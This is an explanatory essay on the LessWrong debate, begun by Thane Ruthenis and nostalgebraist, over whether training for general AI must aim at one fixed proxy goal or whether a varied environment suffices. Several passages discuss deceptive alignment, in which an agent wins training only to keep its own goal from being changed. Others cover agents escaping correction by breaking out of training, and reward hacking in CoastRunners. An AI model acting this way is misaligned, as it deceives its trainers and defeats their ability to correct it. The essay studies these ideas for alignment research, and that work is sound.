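# Must training for general AI aim at a fixed proxy of approved values, or is a varied environment enough?

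## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle nearly any intellectual task a person can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Developers produce AI systems by training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a network of numbers over many attempts at a task until the network does it well. Theorists of AI safety disagree about what training must reward to produce general ability, and about what goals the resulting system will have. On one view, training must direct a system's problem-solving towards a single goal in every situation, so a system that becomes capable will also pursue something close to what its training rewarded. On the other view, an environment with enough to do in it is sufficient to produce general ability, because learning helps an agent achieve whatever goals it has.

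If capable agents have to be single-minded, a small error in their goal could have enormous consequences. Otherwise, designers have more leeway but lose one way of predicting an agent's goals.

Both views appear in full on LessWrong, a forum where much of the theory of AI risk was first published. Thane Ruthenis, who researches agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they come to have goals), posted *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* there on 28 December 2022. A wrapper-mind is, roughly, an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. A commenter argued against the post in a very long exchange below it.

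### How training changes an agent

A program that learns to play a boat-racing video game is an agent because it chooses actions that affect what happens next. It chooses them using a neural network, a long calculation that takes in the picture on the screen and produces a command such as "steer left". The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. One race, from the start to the reset, is an episode. At the end of each episode, the reward function (R), a rule that the programmers wrote, turns the events of the race into a score.

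The outer optimiser is whatever process, outside the agent, changes the agent according to how it performed. For neural networks this is usually some form of gradient descent, which estimates for every weight whether nudging it up or down would improve the result, and then nudges it. One simple version for game-playing agents comes to this:

change in weights = step size × (score − usual score) × (direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

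So after an unusually good race, the agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat everything it did, including any pointless wiggle, and after a bad race it becomes slightly less likely to. A manoeuvre that the agent never tries is not reinforced, however well it would have scored. Evolution also counts as an outer optimiser, because it changes a species according to which animals leave descendants.

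R can differ from the purpose behind it, which is the intended goal, G. Here, the programmers presumably want the boat to win. The boat in the LessWrong thread comes from a real game, CoastRunners. Ruthenis noted that the game gave rewards for smashing into particular objects, not for winning. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and collect points, which kept it from regularly reaching the finish line.

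Ruthenis at first used R for both the rewards and the goal behind them, G, and separated the two later in the thread. The prediction was always that agents would come to aim at the natural goal the rewards cluster around, not at the reward signal itself. If R rewarded winning, for example, G would be "win the race". If the rewards follow no pattern, as when winning earns points in some races and loses them in others depending on random details of the scene, there is no simple G, and no description of R is shorter than R itself.

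The commenter doubted that R alone determines a goal, even in simple cases. What training puts into the weights depends on both R and what the agent happens to do. A boat that finds the lagoon early may learn something quite different from a boat that never finds it, even if both are trained with the same R. Ruthenis used the term "outer-approved values" for the aims that the outer optimiser actually reinforces, whether or not anybody intended them. In CoastRunners, these values had to do with hitting objects.

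An agent's own values are whatever guides its choices. The boat agent might develop a preference for elegant loops that no score rewarded. It might also learn to value a proxy, or correlate, which is something that usually accompanies a goal but doesn't always. For example, speed is a proxy for winning because the fast boat wins on most courses, but it crashes on a course full of hairpin turns.

### Rules of thumb and the machinery that makes them

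A heuristic is a learned rule of thumb that works in a limited range of situations, such as "slow down before a bend". With enough of them, an agent can race well on courses like the ones it practised on. Ruthenis imagined races held in three dimensions or in space, races steered with a ship's real controls instead of a keyboard, and races won by designing the fastest boat or training the best pilot. An agent cannot memorize rules for all of these, so it needs a heuristics generator, which is internal machinery that works out new heuristics for situations the existing ones do not cover. Ruthenis regards this capacity as nearly the same thing as general intelligence. The commenter agreed that a competent agent has it, but the two disagree about what purpose it serves.

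A contextual goal guides an agent's decisions only in situations that trigger it. The boat agent might try to drive in loops whenever it is in a lagoon and try to overtake whenever a rival is just ahead, without ranking either goal above the other. A context-independent goal guides decisions in every situation, including unfamiliar ones. An agent with the context-independent goal of winning would start the spaceship race by working out what counts as winning there.

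Agents can also learn without the outer optimiser. An agent with some memory of its first two laps may take a bend better on the third, although its weights have not changed since the race began. Its activations, the temporary signals passing through the network, have changed instead, and the reset erases them. This is in-context learning. Language models do it when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a conversation. It matters to the dispute because it might let an agent improve by some standard other than R.

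### Where the dispute came from

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022) named such agents "wrapper-minds" in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, posted on 17 June. An earlier post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, had questioned many AI safety theorists' assumption that a superintelligence will have one goal and never change it.

A wrapper-mind in the full sense keeps its ultimate goal in a part of itself that its own thinking cannot revise, and it uses all its other abilities to pursue that goal. To illustrate this, nostalgebraist compares it with a child of eight who loves spaceships. At eighteen the same person may love astronautical engineering, and at thirty the theory of spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet), because people's values grow along with their understanding. A wrapper-mind has the thirty-year-old's abilities but still pursues the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship,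 even though it may well understand that the idea is childish.

On this account, such an agent is dangerous even when its goal is nearly right, because a powerful optimiser pushes things to extremes and wrecks whatever the goal leaves out. But nostalgebraist saw no reason to think wrapper-minds inevitable. People aren't wrapper-minds, and their abilities look more like general tools that they can apply to one subgoal after another. Most machine-learning models aren't wrapper-minds either. The exceptions are systems that developers built that way on purpose, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which has a search procedure wrapped around it but plays well even without it. So nostalgebraist put the question of how to avoid building a wrapper-mind ahead of the question of how to give one the right goal.

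Commenters under nostalgebraist's post found the boundary less clear. Darcey imagined a paperclip-maximiser that has to learn from people what a paperclip is, and so keeps changing what it makes. Donald Hobson objected that a changeable goal isn't reassuring in itself, since an agent might switch from paperclips to staples on seeing a walrus in a hat. Vladimir Nesov argued that AGIs that start without a fixed goal might later build agents that have one, or turn themselves into such agents. His claim is about what AGIs would do once they are capable, and it could be true whichever side is right about training.

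Alex Turner, replying in the same comments, thought wrapper-minds extremely unlikely to come into existence. Turner and Quintin Pope were the main developers of shard theory, which describes an agent's values as a collection of shards, learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. In an example from nostalgebraist, a parent who claims to love a child unconditionally learns of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's. The parent may realise that the love would not survive the change. Turner thought this realisation would give the parent a better description of their values without changing the values themselves. The love was always an influence that became active for someone who shared enough with the child the parent knew. The boat agent might likewise have one shard that pushes it left when it sees a lagoon and another that speeds it up behind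 a rival, and the active shards would determine where it goes.

Ruthenis accepted shard theory as a description of a stage that agents pass through. Ruthenis's earlier post, *Value Formation*, had considered the shortcut of connecting an agent's general problem-solver directly to the outer objective, which would make the agent a proper wrapper-mind. That shortcut requires the agent's world model to represent the objective already. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training still pushes agents toward becoming wrapper-minds, by a roundabout route that may stop partway. Ruthenis's example of stopping partway is people, who switch aims all the time, though someone determined to earn a first million dollars can behave for a while much as a wrapper-mind would.

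### What each side claims

Deep in the thread, Ruthenis claims that training set-ups capable of producing AGI push towards agents that are mainly concerned with pursuing some proxy for the outer-approved values, hard and in every context. We can call this the single-goal claim. Ruthenis's reason is that the heuristics generator improves only if something favours its improvements, and for most of training only the outer optimiser can do that. The post had opened with a bolder claim, that a strong enough agent would represent R explicitly and pursue nothing else, although Ruthenis added that real training would not produce agents that fit this description exactly.

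The commenter's alternative might be called the rich-world claim. It holds that the heuristics generator improves mainly through contact with a world that offers many natural subgoals and many ways to pursue each. CoastRunners offers too few of both. A better environment for the boat agent would have cargo to carry, hulls to patch and weather to read. Learning would help the agent with any of these tasks, whatever its final goal. Designers would also need an agent that is goal-directed in a general way, and it would probably help to give it something like schooling or books at the start. The commenter did not think designers would need to tailor the environment to reward each aspect of generating heuristics.

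The single-goal claim can mean at least three things, and the commenter's answer depended on which.

On the necessity reading, the claim is that AGI will emerge only from training that targets a context-independent proxy. The commenter rejected this outright. It is the easiest reading to refute, because a single generally capable agent trained without such a target would disprove it.

The words could also mean that the people who build AGI will have some such proxy in mind when they write R, whether or not they need one. The commenter declined to judge whether this is true, seeing no good basis for assuming what those people will be thinking. What developers write and do would be evidence on this point, but it would not reveal much about the agents, since designers can aim at a goal and miss it.

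The drift claim is that, whatever the designers intend, repeated updates move agents towards a single goal close to the rewarded one. Ruthenis put the most work into defending this claim, and expects agents to move towards such a goal even when they never reach it. The commenter granted that under many plausible set-ups an agent will end up caring about something correlated with R, but doubted whether more training and more variety would bring it ever closer to R, and whether it would govern the agent in all contexts.

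Either claim, necessity or drift, could be true without the other. A rich world with no single target might produce a general agent whose many aims later settle into one. The commenter would then be right about what training needs, and Ruthenis would be right about where agents end up. Alternatively, training might have to reward one thing consistently to produce a general agent, yet leave that agent with a mix of contextual goals that together happen to produce good scores.

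### Structure and direction

The commenter first objected that *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* treated two questions as one. The first question is about the structure of an agent's motivation. The agent could be a wrapper-mind, a creature of reflexes, a bundle of competing control loops or a hierarchy of smaller agents. The second is about direction, or what the motivation is for, which could be R itself, a single correlate of R or a family of correlates.

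Settling one claim does not settle the other. A boat agent could be a wrapper-mind whose one fixed goal is speed, which is only a proxy for winning. Another could have no overall goal and still win reliably, because its separate habits of overtaking, cornering and avoiding rocks happen to produce a win on every course it meets. An argument that training favours agents that win gives no reason to expect one of these agents over the other, or to think that either cares about winning for its own sake.

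The difficulty is greater if the speed-lover is clever enough to understand that the outer optimiser will alter it whenever it loses. It then has a reason to win every training race, so that it can go fast later. Its scores match those of an agent that simply wants to win, and the outer optimiser uses only the scores. The commenter concluded that we cannot tell from selection pressure alone which of the two agents training will produce.

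Ruthenis replied that an agent which works out what R is and acts on it is in effect pursuing R, and that the situations in which it would stop doing so become fewer as training covers more of them. Ruthenis also could not see how an agent would keep pursuing R across sufficiently varied situations unless something inside it kept directing the whole agent towards R. On this argument, a claim about the agent's behaviour is also a claim about its internal structure.

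The commenter would reject this step because an agent that serves R only as a means will abandon it once doing so no longer serves its ends. What the agent does then depends on the structure and direction of its motives, which can't be determined from its training record. The agent that loves speed, for example, no longer has a reason to look for a finish line when it is on open water and nobody is keeping score.

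## The argument that training must aim at one goal

In its first form, Ruthenis's argument for the single-goal claim starts from the premise that outer optimisers such as gradient descent and evolution are greedy, meaning that they make whatever small change improves performance now and never accept a loss for a later gain. Each change corrects the agent, so corrections tend to shrink as training goes on. An agent that needs no further correction must already perform well in every training environment. Ruthenis argued that if these environments are varied enough, no collection of habits can perform well in all of them, because whatever the habits jointly aim at will diverge from the rewarded goal in at least one. Only an agent that represents the rewarded goal and explicitly aims at it will do well in every environment.

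The commenter thought this was close to a tautology. Suppose someone trains the boat agent on a thousand courses and it learns to pursue speed instead of winning. A defender can always answer that a thousand courses were too few or that training stopped too soon, so no result could count against the claim. It then amounts to saying that if we select hard enough for an agent that pursues R, we'll get an agent that pursues R.

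Ruthenis at first accepted the description. On this view, ideal training, with complete variety and no remaining error, would pick out R uniquely, and real training approximates that ideal. But it is unclear why real training should be measured against that ideal since, as the commenter pointed out, anyone can define "hard enough" to get the agent they expect. An agent can also escape correction without caring about R if it stops exploring, systematically avoids rewards or breaks out of the training process.

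### The argument step by step

Ruthenis then set the ideal aside and started again from a limit on memory. The argument that came out of this, as Ruthenis summarised it late in the thread, goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with limited memory can't store heuristics for every situation in a sufficiently varied environment, so general intelligence requires a heuristics generator.
2. Training will make the generator powerful only if it explores enough to find slightly better versions of it, and reinforces those slightly more than versions that are no better.
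3. That takes some measure of "better", which could be the outer optimiser's reward function or the agent's own values.
4. An agent can improve by its own values, independently of the reward, only if it deliberately exploits the training process, or if it learns within an episode about as well as training improves it between episodes. Both require a generator that is already well developed.
5. For most of training, then, the generator improves only in ways that serve outer-approved values.
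6. So the generator of an AGI will have developed in the service of outer-approved values, and the agent will mainly pursue a close correlate of them in every context.

Unlike the first version, this one makes claims that could turn out to be false.

Some made-up numbers show the idea behind step 1. If the boat agent has room for a thousand rules, and each kind of course needs fifty of its own, the agent can master twenty kinds. If it faces ten thousand kinds, it will have to work out most of its rules during the race. Ruthenis thought that a course that changes during the race, or occasionally strands the boat somewhere odd, would have much the same effect. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already made a similar argument that the more varied the environments, the greater the advantage in training of a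 network that searches for good actions itself over one that stores ready-made answers.

A recent theorem lends some support to this step. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that any agent that performs close to the best possible level across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An outsider can recover that model by giving the agent a series of goals and observing its choices. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes those assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

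A world model is a large part of what a heuristics generator would need, though not all of it. The theorem doesn't similarly support step 6, because someone outside the agent supplies each goal. If anything, it describes agents that will adopt whichever goal they are given.

Steps 2 to 5 explain which improvements survive training. Suppose the boat agent usually scores 50. In one race it uses its generator to find a faster way round a hairpin bend and scores 60. Training strengthens everything that contributed, including the generator and the habit of using it for racing. In another race the agent uses the generator to find a more elegant loop. The generator works equally well, but the score is still 50, or lower because loops take time. Training strengthens neither the generator nor the habit of using it for loops. Ruthenis expected that after many episodes the agent would have a very advanced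 general-purpose generator but use it only to win.

On this account, the generator itself could be quite unspecialised. It might spend a whole episode on boat design, as long as the agent arrived at it by working out what would help it win. Ruthenis called step 4 a crux, and would probably have moved towards shard theory without it. Whether an agent can practise things that training doesn't reward is a large question, and Ruthenis conceded that the original post had not considered set-ups in which something other than an episode's reward changes the weights.

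### Whether the generator has to serve G

Step 6 is a stronger claim than step 5. Even if aiming at G earns the generator extra reinforcement, and an AGI's generator needs a great deal of it, the commenter objected that the generator may not have to aim at G, because varied and demanding training might provide enough reinforcement anyway.

Ruthenis argued that training would fall short without this aim because a training process that can't reliably point the generator at G won't consistently favour better versions over worse ones, so the generator will stop improving. The commenter also denied this, because an agent can use its generator to do well at G merely as a means to something else, and the generator will be reinforced just as much. For example, the agent that loves speed wins every training race so that training won't change it.

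Ruthenis answered that such an agent already understands a lot about its own training. The agent's strategy, usually called deceptive alignment, is to perform well by the trainers' standard in order to protect different aims of its own. Ruthenis fully expected capable agents to do this, but only after the generator had developed for some time under the influence of G. The commenter also had in mind a possibility that requires no deception. If the generator is a general tool, racing problems will improve it for every other purpose, which will benefit the agent's other goals.

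Step 6 also assumes that a generator's job is to work out how to pursue a goal in an unfamiliar situation. So Ruthenis asked what an agent without any context-independent goal would use it for. The commenter replied that whatever the agent perceives there will activate some contextual goal, perhaps to find out what its controls do. An agent that wants to win has to begin in much the same way, since it doesn't yet know what counts as winning there. Ruthenis accepted that gathering information might come first, but still expected the agent to settle on a main goal afterwards and use the generator to pursue it.

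### Scarcity and the settings that produce AGI

An agent that cares about G might also care about other things. Ruthenis argued that scarcity would lead training to remove every competing goal, because over enough episodes each one would hurt the agent's performance. Training will sometimes leave the agent with very few resources, such as barely enough fuel to finish a boat race. If the agent spends some of that fuel on a loop, it loses, and training weakens its liking for loops in proportion to the damage. An agent that passes up spare fuel will also lose some races, so training instils a drive to collect whatever resources might help.

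The commenter accepted this in theory but replied that real training never runs long enough to remove every such tendency. A circuit that steers the boat into loops stays in the weights until something disconnects or overwrites it.

Scarcity also removes only the goals that hurt performance. A liking for loops that switches off when fuel is low doesn't hurt performance on the hard courses, and neither does one that becomes active only after the finish line. Animals, similarly, play when they are safe and well fed, and stop when a predator appears. The pressure that Ruthenis describes could therefore produce an agent that still has other goals but sets them aside in an emergency.

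Another reason Ruthenis expected general ability and a well-specified goal to arrive together is that the same training settings favour both. To make an agent inventive, developers need varied, hard scenarios and an exploration policy curious enough to find strange solutions, and they need to reward the ones that work. No rule can reward creativity as such, because creative solutions are unexpected. Training therefore has to recognise creativity by its usefulness for something, which Ruthenis thought could only be G. So a process that consistently rewards useful inventions will also teach the agent clearly what they should be useful for, and the further a process falls short of this, the less likely it is to produce AGI.

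The weak point is the word "only". As the commenter pointed out, an agent can itself find an invention useful for whatever goal it has. Varied problems make an agent inventive, and their variety can increase enormously while the scoring stays the same. A programmer could set the boat agent a million different courses and reward it for speed on every one.

### Power and accuracy

Two quantities that are correlated in ordinary cases often stop being correlated in extreme ones. Ruthenis used this to argue that a more powerful generator needs a more accurate goal. Suppose the boat agent's goal is speed. With a weak generator, it finds better throttle settings and wins more races. With a stronger one, it finds that the boat goes faster without its hull plates, and the boat sinks before the finish. The extra power has lowered the score, so training won't reinforce it until the agent's goal moves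 closer to winning. The goal might become a high average speed over the whole course, for example, and then a little more power would raise the score again.

Power and accuracy would rise together in this way until the agent became capable of deceptive alignment. If the agent never tried a goal closer to G, its generator would stop improving and the agent would not become an AGI.

The commenter doubted that training must make an agent care about closer and closer correlates of G, and compared the idea to a mistake about evolution. Natural selection favours individuals that are fitter than their rivals, but the population's average absolute fitness need not keep rising. Trees that compete for light grow taller and put more energy into their trunks, and the forest as a whole may be no better off. In the same way, training can favour some influences inside an agent over others without producing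 steadily closer correlates of G.

A footnote in Ruthenis's own *Value Formation* gives a reason to expect accuracy to stall. It describes an agent whose goal agrees with the target in 95% of cases. Training could improve either the goal or the agent's skill at pursuing it. It will mostly improve the skill, because an agent that isn't yet superhumanly good at optimising probably can't pursue its goal well enough for the remaining error to matter. By the time the agent is that capable, it will probably understand its training well enough to protect the goal. Accuracy would keep rising past that point only if the error began to lower the agent's training score before the agent learned to hide it.

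So the argument leads at best to an agent with a proxy for G, as Ruthenis acknowledged. The original post predicted that blind processes such as gradient descent would fail badly at giving an agent a chosen goal. This is the problem of inner alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' term for making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained on. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and it will score equally well in training either way.

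Ruthenis also allowed that an agent might pursue different correlates of G in different contexts, and claimed only that these correlates would get closer to G on average. Such an agent could be very good at winning without pursuing any single goal across contexts.

### How habits might become a goal

Most of *Value Formation* is about how a general problem-solver gets goals. It begins with an agent that has a model of its world and a set of heuristics that together earn, say, half of the available reward. Training has just given the agent what Ruthenis calls general-purpose search. This search takes the world model and a list of desired conditions, such as "speed 30 knots, hull dry", and finds the actions that would bring the world closest to them.

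Training won't add the rewarded goal to the list, although that would be the obvious next change. The heuristics contain knowledge that the world model lacks. For instance, the boat agent slows down before bends, but its world model doesn't represent why. If the search took over, the agent would lose that knowledge and its score would fall, and a greedy optimiser doesn't make changes that lower the score. Building an internal representation of the rewarded goal might also take many updates, and the search would contribute nothing in the meantime.

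According to Ruthenis, training first makes the search serve the heuristics, which can set its problems, bias its reasoning or overrule its conclusions. Similarly, pain can force people to think about nothing else, fear can keep them from considering a plan, and a reflex can make them jump back from a threat. Meanwhile, the search simulates situations to find which heuristics would become active and what they would bring about, and adds the results to the world model. Eventually, the search can set its own problems.

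The agent then begins to merge its contextual goals, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. Suppose one heuristic keeps the boat fast, another keeps it off the rocks, and together they keep it among the leaders. The agent may conclude that being among the leaders had always been its goal. It then pursues that goal directly and stops caring about speed wherever speed no longer helps. Ruthenis's human example is a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. Once he decides that he really values status, he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.

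Ruthenis gives several reasons for an agent to combine its goals into one. An agent that switches between goals will undo work it did for one while pursuing another. Checking a long list of goals before every decision is slow. And someone with a more abstract principle would know what to do even among aliens, unlike someone who has absorbed only the customs of one small community.

This mechanism differs from the one in the numbered argument because the merging happens in the agent's own thinking, without changing the weights. Showing which improvements the outer optimiser reinforces therefore doesn't tell us what goal the merging will produce. The order of the agent's experiences also matters. Someone who lives in a country with few spiders, but enjoys pictures of them and reads about their biology, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere full of spiders, they may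 find that they're afraid to be near one and settle on liking them from a distance. Had the fear been active from the start, it would have offset some of the interest, and they might have decided that spiders are fairly neat but frightening. Ruthenis concludes that we shouldn't be surprised if the final goal looks nothing like the one that training rewarded. *Value Formation* thus gives a reason to expect a single goal but weakens the case that this goal will be close to G.

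Turner commented that the account relied too heavily on reasoning about what selection would favour. Turner agreed that heuristics probably direct the search at first, but saw no reason why they should ever lose control of it. A set of shards could keep using the search as one more tool.

### Whether training would get there

The drift claim needs evidence that training moves agents towards becoming wrapper-minds, not only that training could stop there. Turner granted that an agent which optimised directly for reward might need no correction in any training scenario. That would show only that training would not change such an agent once it existed. Turner suggested that a population made up entirely of wrapper-minds could be at a kind of Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, the state in which the frequencies of gene variants stay the same from one generation to the next. But this is no evidence that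 any population is moving towards that state. A set of shards that wins at chess, crosses rooms and does whatever else training requires would need no correction either, so training might equally well end there.

Turner also objected to treating every trained agent as aiming at the reward function R with more or less accuracy. Rewards can build a circuit that makes "move right" more likely when a detector for circles becomes active. The network then bases its decisions on round things, and the reward function plays no part in them.

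Ruthenis replied that if the shards steer towards the rewarded goal in every situation, the agent will act like a wrapper-mind. If they don't, it will sometimes score less than a wrapper-mind would, and training will make it more like one wherever a series of small changes leads there. The two disagreed about whether such a series exists. The commenter's example from evolution suggests that it may not. A mutation that made people plan everything around leaving as many descendants as possible might well have spread, but it was probably never a small step away from any actual human brain, and people use their ability to plan to pursue whatever they want.

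Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make the case for drift more carefully in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a motivation as a part of the agent that favours actions it expects to lead to some result, and ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Several would do so equally well. An agent might want reward itself, or it might want long-term power and therefore want to get through training intact. It might also have a patchwork of motivations that each work in certain contexts and together earn the highest possible reward.

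Patchworks have a disadvantage in new environments, which supports Ruthenis's argument. If an agent has no motivation suited to a new task but knows which actions would score well, training will strengthen any broader motivation that leads it to take those actions. With enough new environments, the broad motivations gain influence at the expense of the narrow ones. But Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite plausible that developers will use only a handful of kinds of reward function, in which case a patchwork with one motivation for each would be enough. Patchworks may also be faster than working everything out from a distant goal. And chance events early in training can have lasting effects. If training penalises an agent a few times for a crude way of cheating, the agent may never try a subtler one that would have scored well. A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection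 model*, adds that the model leaves out the effects of an agent's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motivations.

### The cost of explicit optimisation

Another commenter doubted that an agent which worked everything out from one goal would perform well in the first place. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* explains the relevant distinction, which comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A direct optimiser compares the available actions at the moment of choice and takes the best:

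action = the *a* that gives the highest value of *V*(*a*, situation)

An amortised optimiser applies a function that it learned earlier:

action = *f*(situation)

Most of the computation for *f* happens during training. Comparing actions afresh for each decision can take an impractical amount of computation. If a boat has five commands and the agent looks twenty moves ahead, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion, so a real planner has to ignore nearly all of them. Sophisticated systems, including people, seem to combine the two methods.

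DragonGod (2023), in *Consequentialism is in the stars not ourselves*, argued that an outer optimiser, such as evolution, can evaluate everything by one standard, but that the agents it produces can't. Evolution has had vastly more time and computation than any animal, and it doesn't need to predict consequences because it selects on those that have already happened. Animals that injure themselves leave fewer descendants, so evolution produces animals that avoid pain, and these animals don't have to work out how an injury might affect their descendants. DragonGod concluded that the outer process does most of the weighing of consequences, and that the agents follow rules that embody the results and take little computation to apply.

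Ruthenis replied that an agent can plan at a high level and leave the execution to habits. Someone may decide to make coffee after weighing the consequences, without consciously planning each movement of the hand. Once a habit is reliable, the planner can choose it as an action. This is a good answer to the claim that single-minded agents would be too slow. One reader of DragonGod's essay reached a similar compromise, in which powerful AIs use heuristics for most decisions and explicit thought for novel situations.

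The argument doesn't show that the planner will have the same goal every time it runs. A person who plans how to get coffee may plan a holiday an hour later for unrelated reasons, and Ruthenis agreed that people don't have a single objective. The division of labour between habits and the planner may even make a single goal harder to instil. If habits handle everything familiar, the planner's goal affects the score only in unfamiliar cases, so training can correct the goal only in those cases.

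## The argument that a varied world is enough

The commenter who resisted Ruthenis's argument also explained how general ability develops. The explanation starts with an agent that already pursues something, in a world with many things to pursue. Suppose the boat agent currently wants a dry hull. It stuffs canvas into a leak, but water still comes in. It then tries tar, which holds until the first big wave. Next time, it splashes the patch to test it before setting out. The agent now has a heuristic for fixing leaks and the beginnings of a more general one, testing a repair before relying on it, which will also help with ropes and rudders.

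According to the commenter, ordinary learning leads from such episodes to a heuristics generator. The agent links parts of its experience, notices which physical and mental strategies tend to have which results, and forms general concepts. It uses these concepts to make new heuristics and adjust old ones, including heuristics about when to trust another heuristic and when to look for a better one. Nobody has to reward each of these abilities separately, because getting better at learning already gets the agent more of what it is after.

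This works only if skills the agent learns for one purpose help with others. The commenter expected them to, because the same regularities hold everywhere. People use much the same abilities to solve problems on the savannah, in a classroom and in an office.

The argument depends heavily on the agent being goal-directed to begin with. The commenter said that designers would have to build it that way, and that the architecture and training method would have to be roughly right, but didn't give a design. A network with random weights has no goal of keeping a hull dry, however rich its world is. Something has to make it pursue its first goals, and in most training that includes a reward. So the rich-world claim must be that reward has a much smaller role than Ruthenis gave it, not that reward is unnecessary.

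### What the world teaches and what the reward teaches

The commenter thought that most of the useful information behind an agent's abilities comes from its contact with the world. An agent that intends a result can see whether its action produced it. For example, a hungry baby intends to reach a bottle and sends signals from its brain to its arm, but the arm goes off at an angle. The baby adjusts the connection between signals and movement, and its next attempt is a little straighter. More complex intentions develop in the same way. Once the baby has a good enough model of the world, it can also try things out in imagination.

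An example with made-up numbers shows why this is plausible. The result of a boat race, a win or a loss, gives the agent at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If the race lasts ten minutes and the agent sees ten pictures a second, it also receives 6,000 pictures of how the boat, the water and the other boats behaved. If each picture contained only ten bits that the agent couldn't have predicted, the pictures would give it 60,000 bits in total.

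Whether these bits change the weights depends on the learning rule. One simple rule multiplies each update by the difference between the score and the usual score, so a race with the usual score changes nothing, and the agent forgets the 6,000 pictures at the reset. An agent that also trains itself to predict the next picture can learn from every picture, so the commenter's claim is much stronger for that agent.

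Ruthenis raised this difficulty about the example of the baby. Babies learn continuously, and in Ruthenis's view their built-in reward circuitry makes the adjustment. An agent whose weights change only after the race has nothing similar at the start of training. The commenter answered that a training method that changed weights only on reward would be far too slow anyway, because the agent would learn nothing until it succeeded by chance. It couldn't learn from mistakes, exploration, or reaching a checkpoint it had set for itself.

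Reward still has a role in this account. Ruthenis had compared training to a chisel shaped around the intended goal, and the commenter replied that a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. The commenter's example was a dog learning to sit. The owner gives the dog a treat when it sits and nothing when it lies down. The owner's rule has to be related to sitting, but it needn't capture the idea of sitting precisely. The training works mainly because the dog can already nearly do what the owner wants and likes treats enough to try things.

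Ruthenis found the example helpful but noted that a dog owner watches the dog and adapts. A fixed reward function can't do that, and most training used fixed ones. The dog also starts with a brain that evolved over a very long time, whereas Ruthenis was usually thinking of networks that start from random weights.

### Training days

The commenter replied most directly to the single-goal claim by proposing a way to train an agent without any overall target. Each "training day", the agent faces repeated trials of a new task, such as stacking crates one day and finding a hidden lever the next. For every trial it completes, it gets something it likes, as a rat might get sugar water, a child a new toy, or an adult money. The criterion for success changes with the task and needn't be related to human values. The commenter still expected an agent to develop its thinking and skills this way.

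The example works well against a claim that training must aim at a proxy for what people value, because shell-sorting isn't a proxy for anything very important. But Ruthenis's "outer-approved values" are whatever training reinforces, so they needn't be human values. The training days also have something in common. If the rat gets sugar water every time, Ruthenis could say that training consistently favours getting it, with crates and levers as the means.

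Designers could also vary the prize, with sugar water on Monday, warmth on Tuesday and company on Wednesday. The days would then have no single prize in common. A rat that pursued "whatever the day's prize is" would behave the same way as a rat with three separate likings. Ruthenis allowed for something like this elsewhere in the thread, expecting a realistic reward scheme to produce several natural goals.

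The example is also hard to apply to artificial agents. Rats like sugar before the experiment begins, so the experimenter can use it to teach them almost anything. A new network has no likings, so its designers have to produce them by training or build in some equivalent. The training days explain how an agent with a few simple desires could acquire general skills, but not how it acquired those desires.

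### A tool that accepts any subgoal

The commenter proposed that the heuristics generator could be a subroutine that other parts of the agent call. A sorting routine, for example, puts a list in order without any information about whether the list contains salaries or race results, and that information wouldn't improve the sorting. Similarly, the generator would take in a subgoal and return heuristics for achieving it, while another component would keep track of what the subgoal was for.

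Suppose the boat agent enters one of Ruthenis's stranger races, which it can win only by designing the fastest boat. Once it works out that it must build a fast boat, it needs to think about the shape of the hull, the weight of the materials and the drag of the water. The goal of winning the race led it to this task but contains no information about drag. The commenter argued that a generator that always had to consider the final goal might even perform worse, since the goal would distract it from the information it needed.

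It would also be hard to train a generator that was good only at winning races. If winning requires piloting in one race, shipbuilding in the next and teaching a pilot in the one after that, the generator has to handle almost any subgoal the rest of the agent gives it.

The separation can't be complete, though. If a boat goes faster without its hull plates, a generator with only the goal "build a fast boat" will recommend removing them, so the agent needs some way to notice that the boat would then sink. A planner could check each proposal against the goal of winning, as Ruthenis would expect. Equally, a separate contextual goal, such as staying afloat, could become active whenever the agent imagines water coming in. Both kinds of agent would keep the plates on, so the need for a check doesn't show which kind we have.

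Ruthenis first placed the generator above all the agent's heuristics, with the power to suppress or rewrite them when a changed environment made them harmful. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* asked why the shards couldn't instead use the generator for a while. A rule such as "in a strange place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" would tell the agent when to call on it. The agent would store the new heuristics in memory, and its shards would carry on as before with more heuristics available. This agrees with nostalgebraist's picture of human abilities as general tools. Ruthenis had no firm view of the generator's structure, and thought it might be a fixed wrapper, a product of many interacting shards, or something more convoluted.

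### Whether training decides what the tool is for

Ruthenis's main reply was that training strengthens the generator together with the habit of using it to win. The agent would therefore use this general tool only for rewarded ends, as a company might own a machine that can make anything but use it only for boat parts.

The commenter agreed about the entanglement but disputed the word "only". An agent may call on its generator many times in one episode, each time with a different subgoal. If it calls forty times in each of a hundred races, and only the first call in each race is about how to win, then 3,900 of the 4,000 calls are about leaks, maps, fuel and other subgoals. When the agent wins, training strengthens all the habits that led to those calls, which might include asking about leaks whenever the floor is wet.

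This leads to a dilemma for Ruthenis. If the environments vary widely, the agent will use the generator for nearly every kind of subgoal, but it is hard to see how the generator could become general in environments that vary little.

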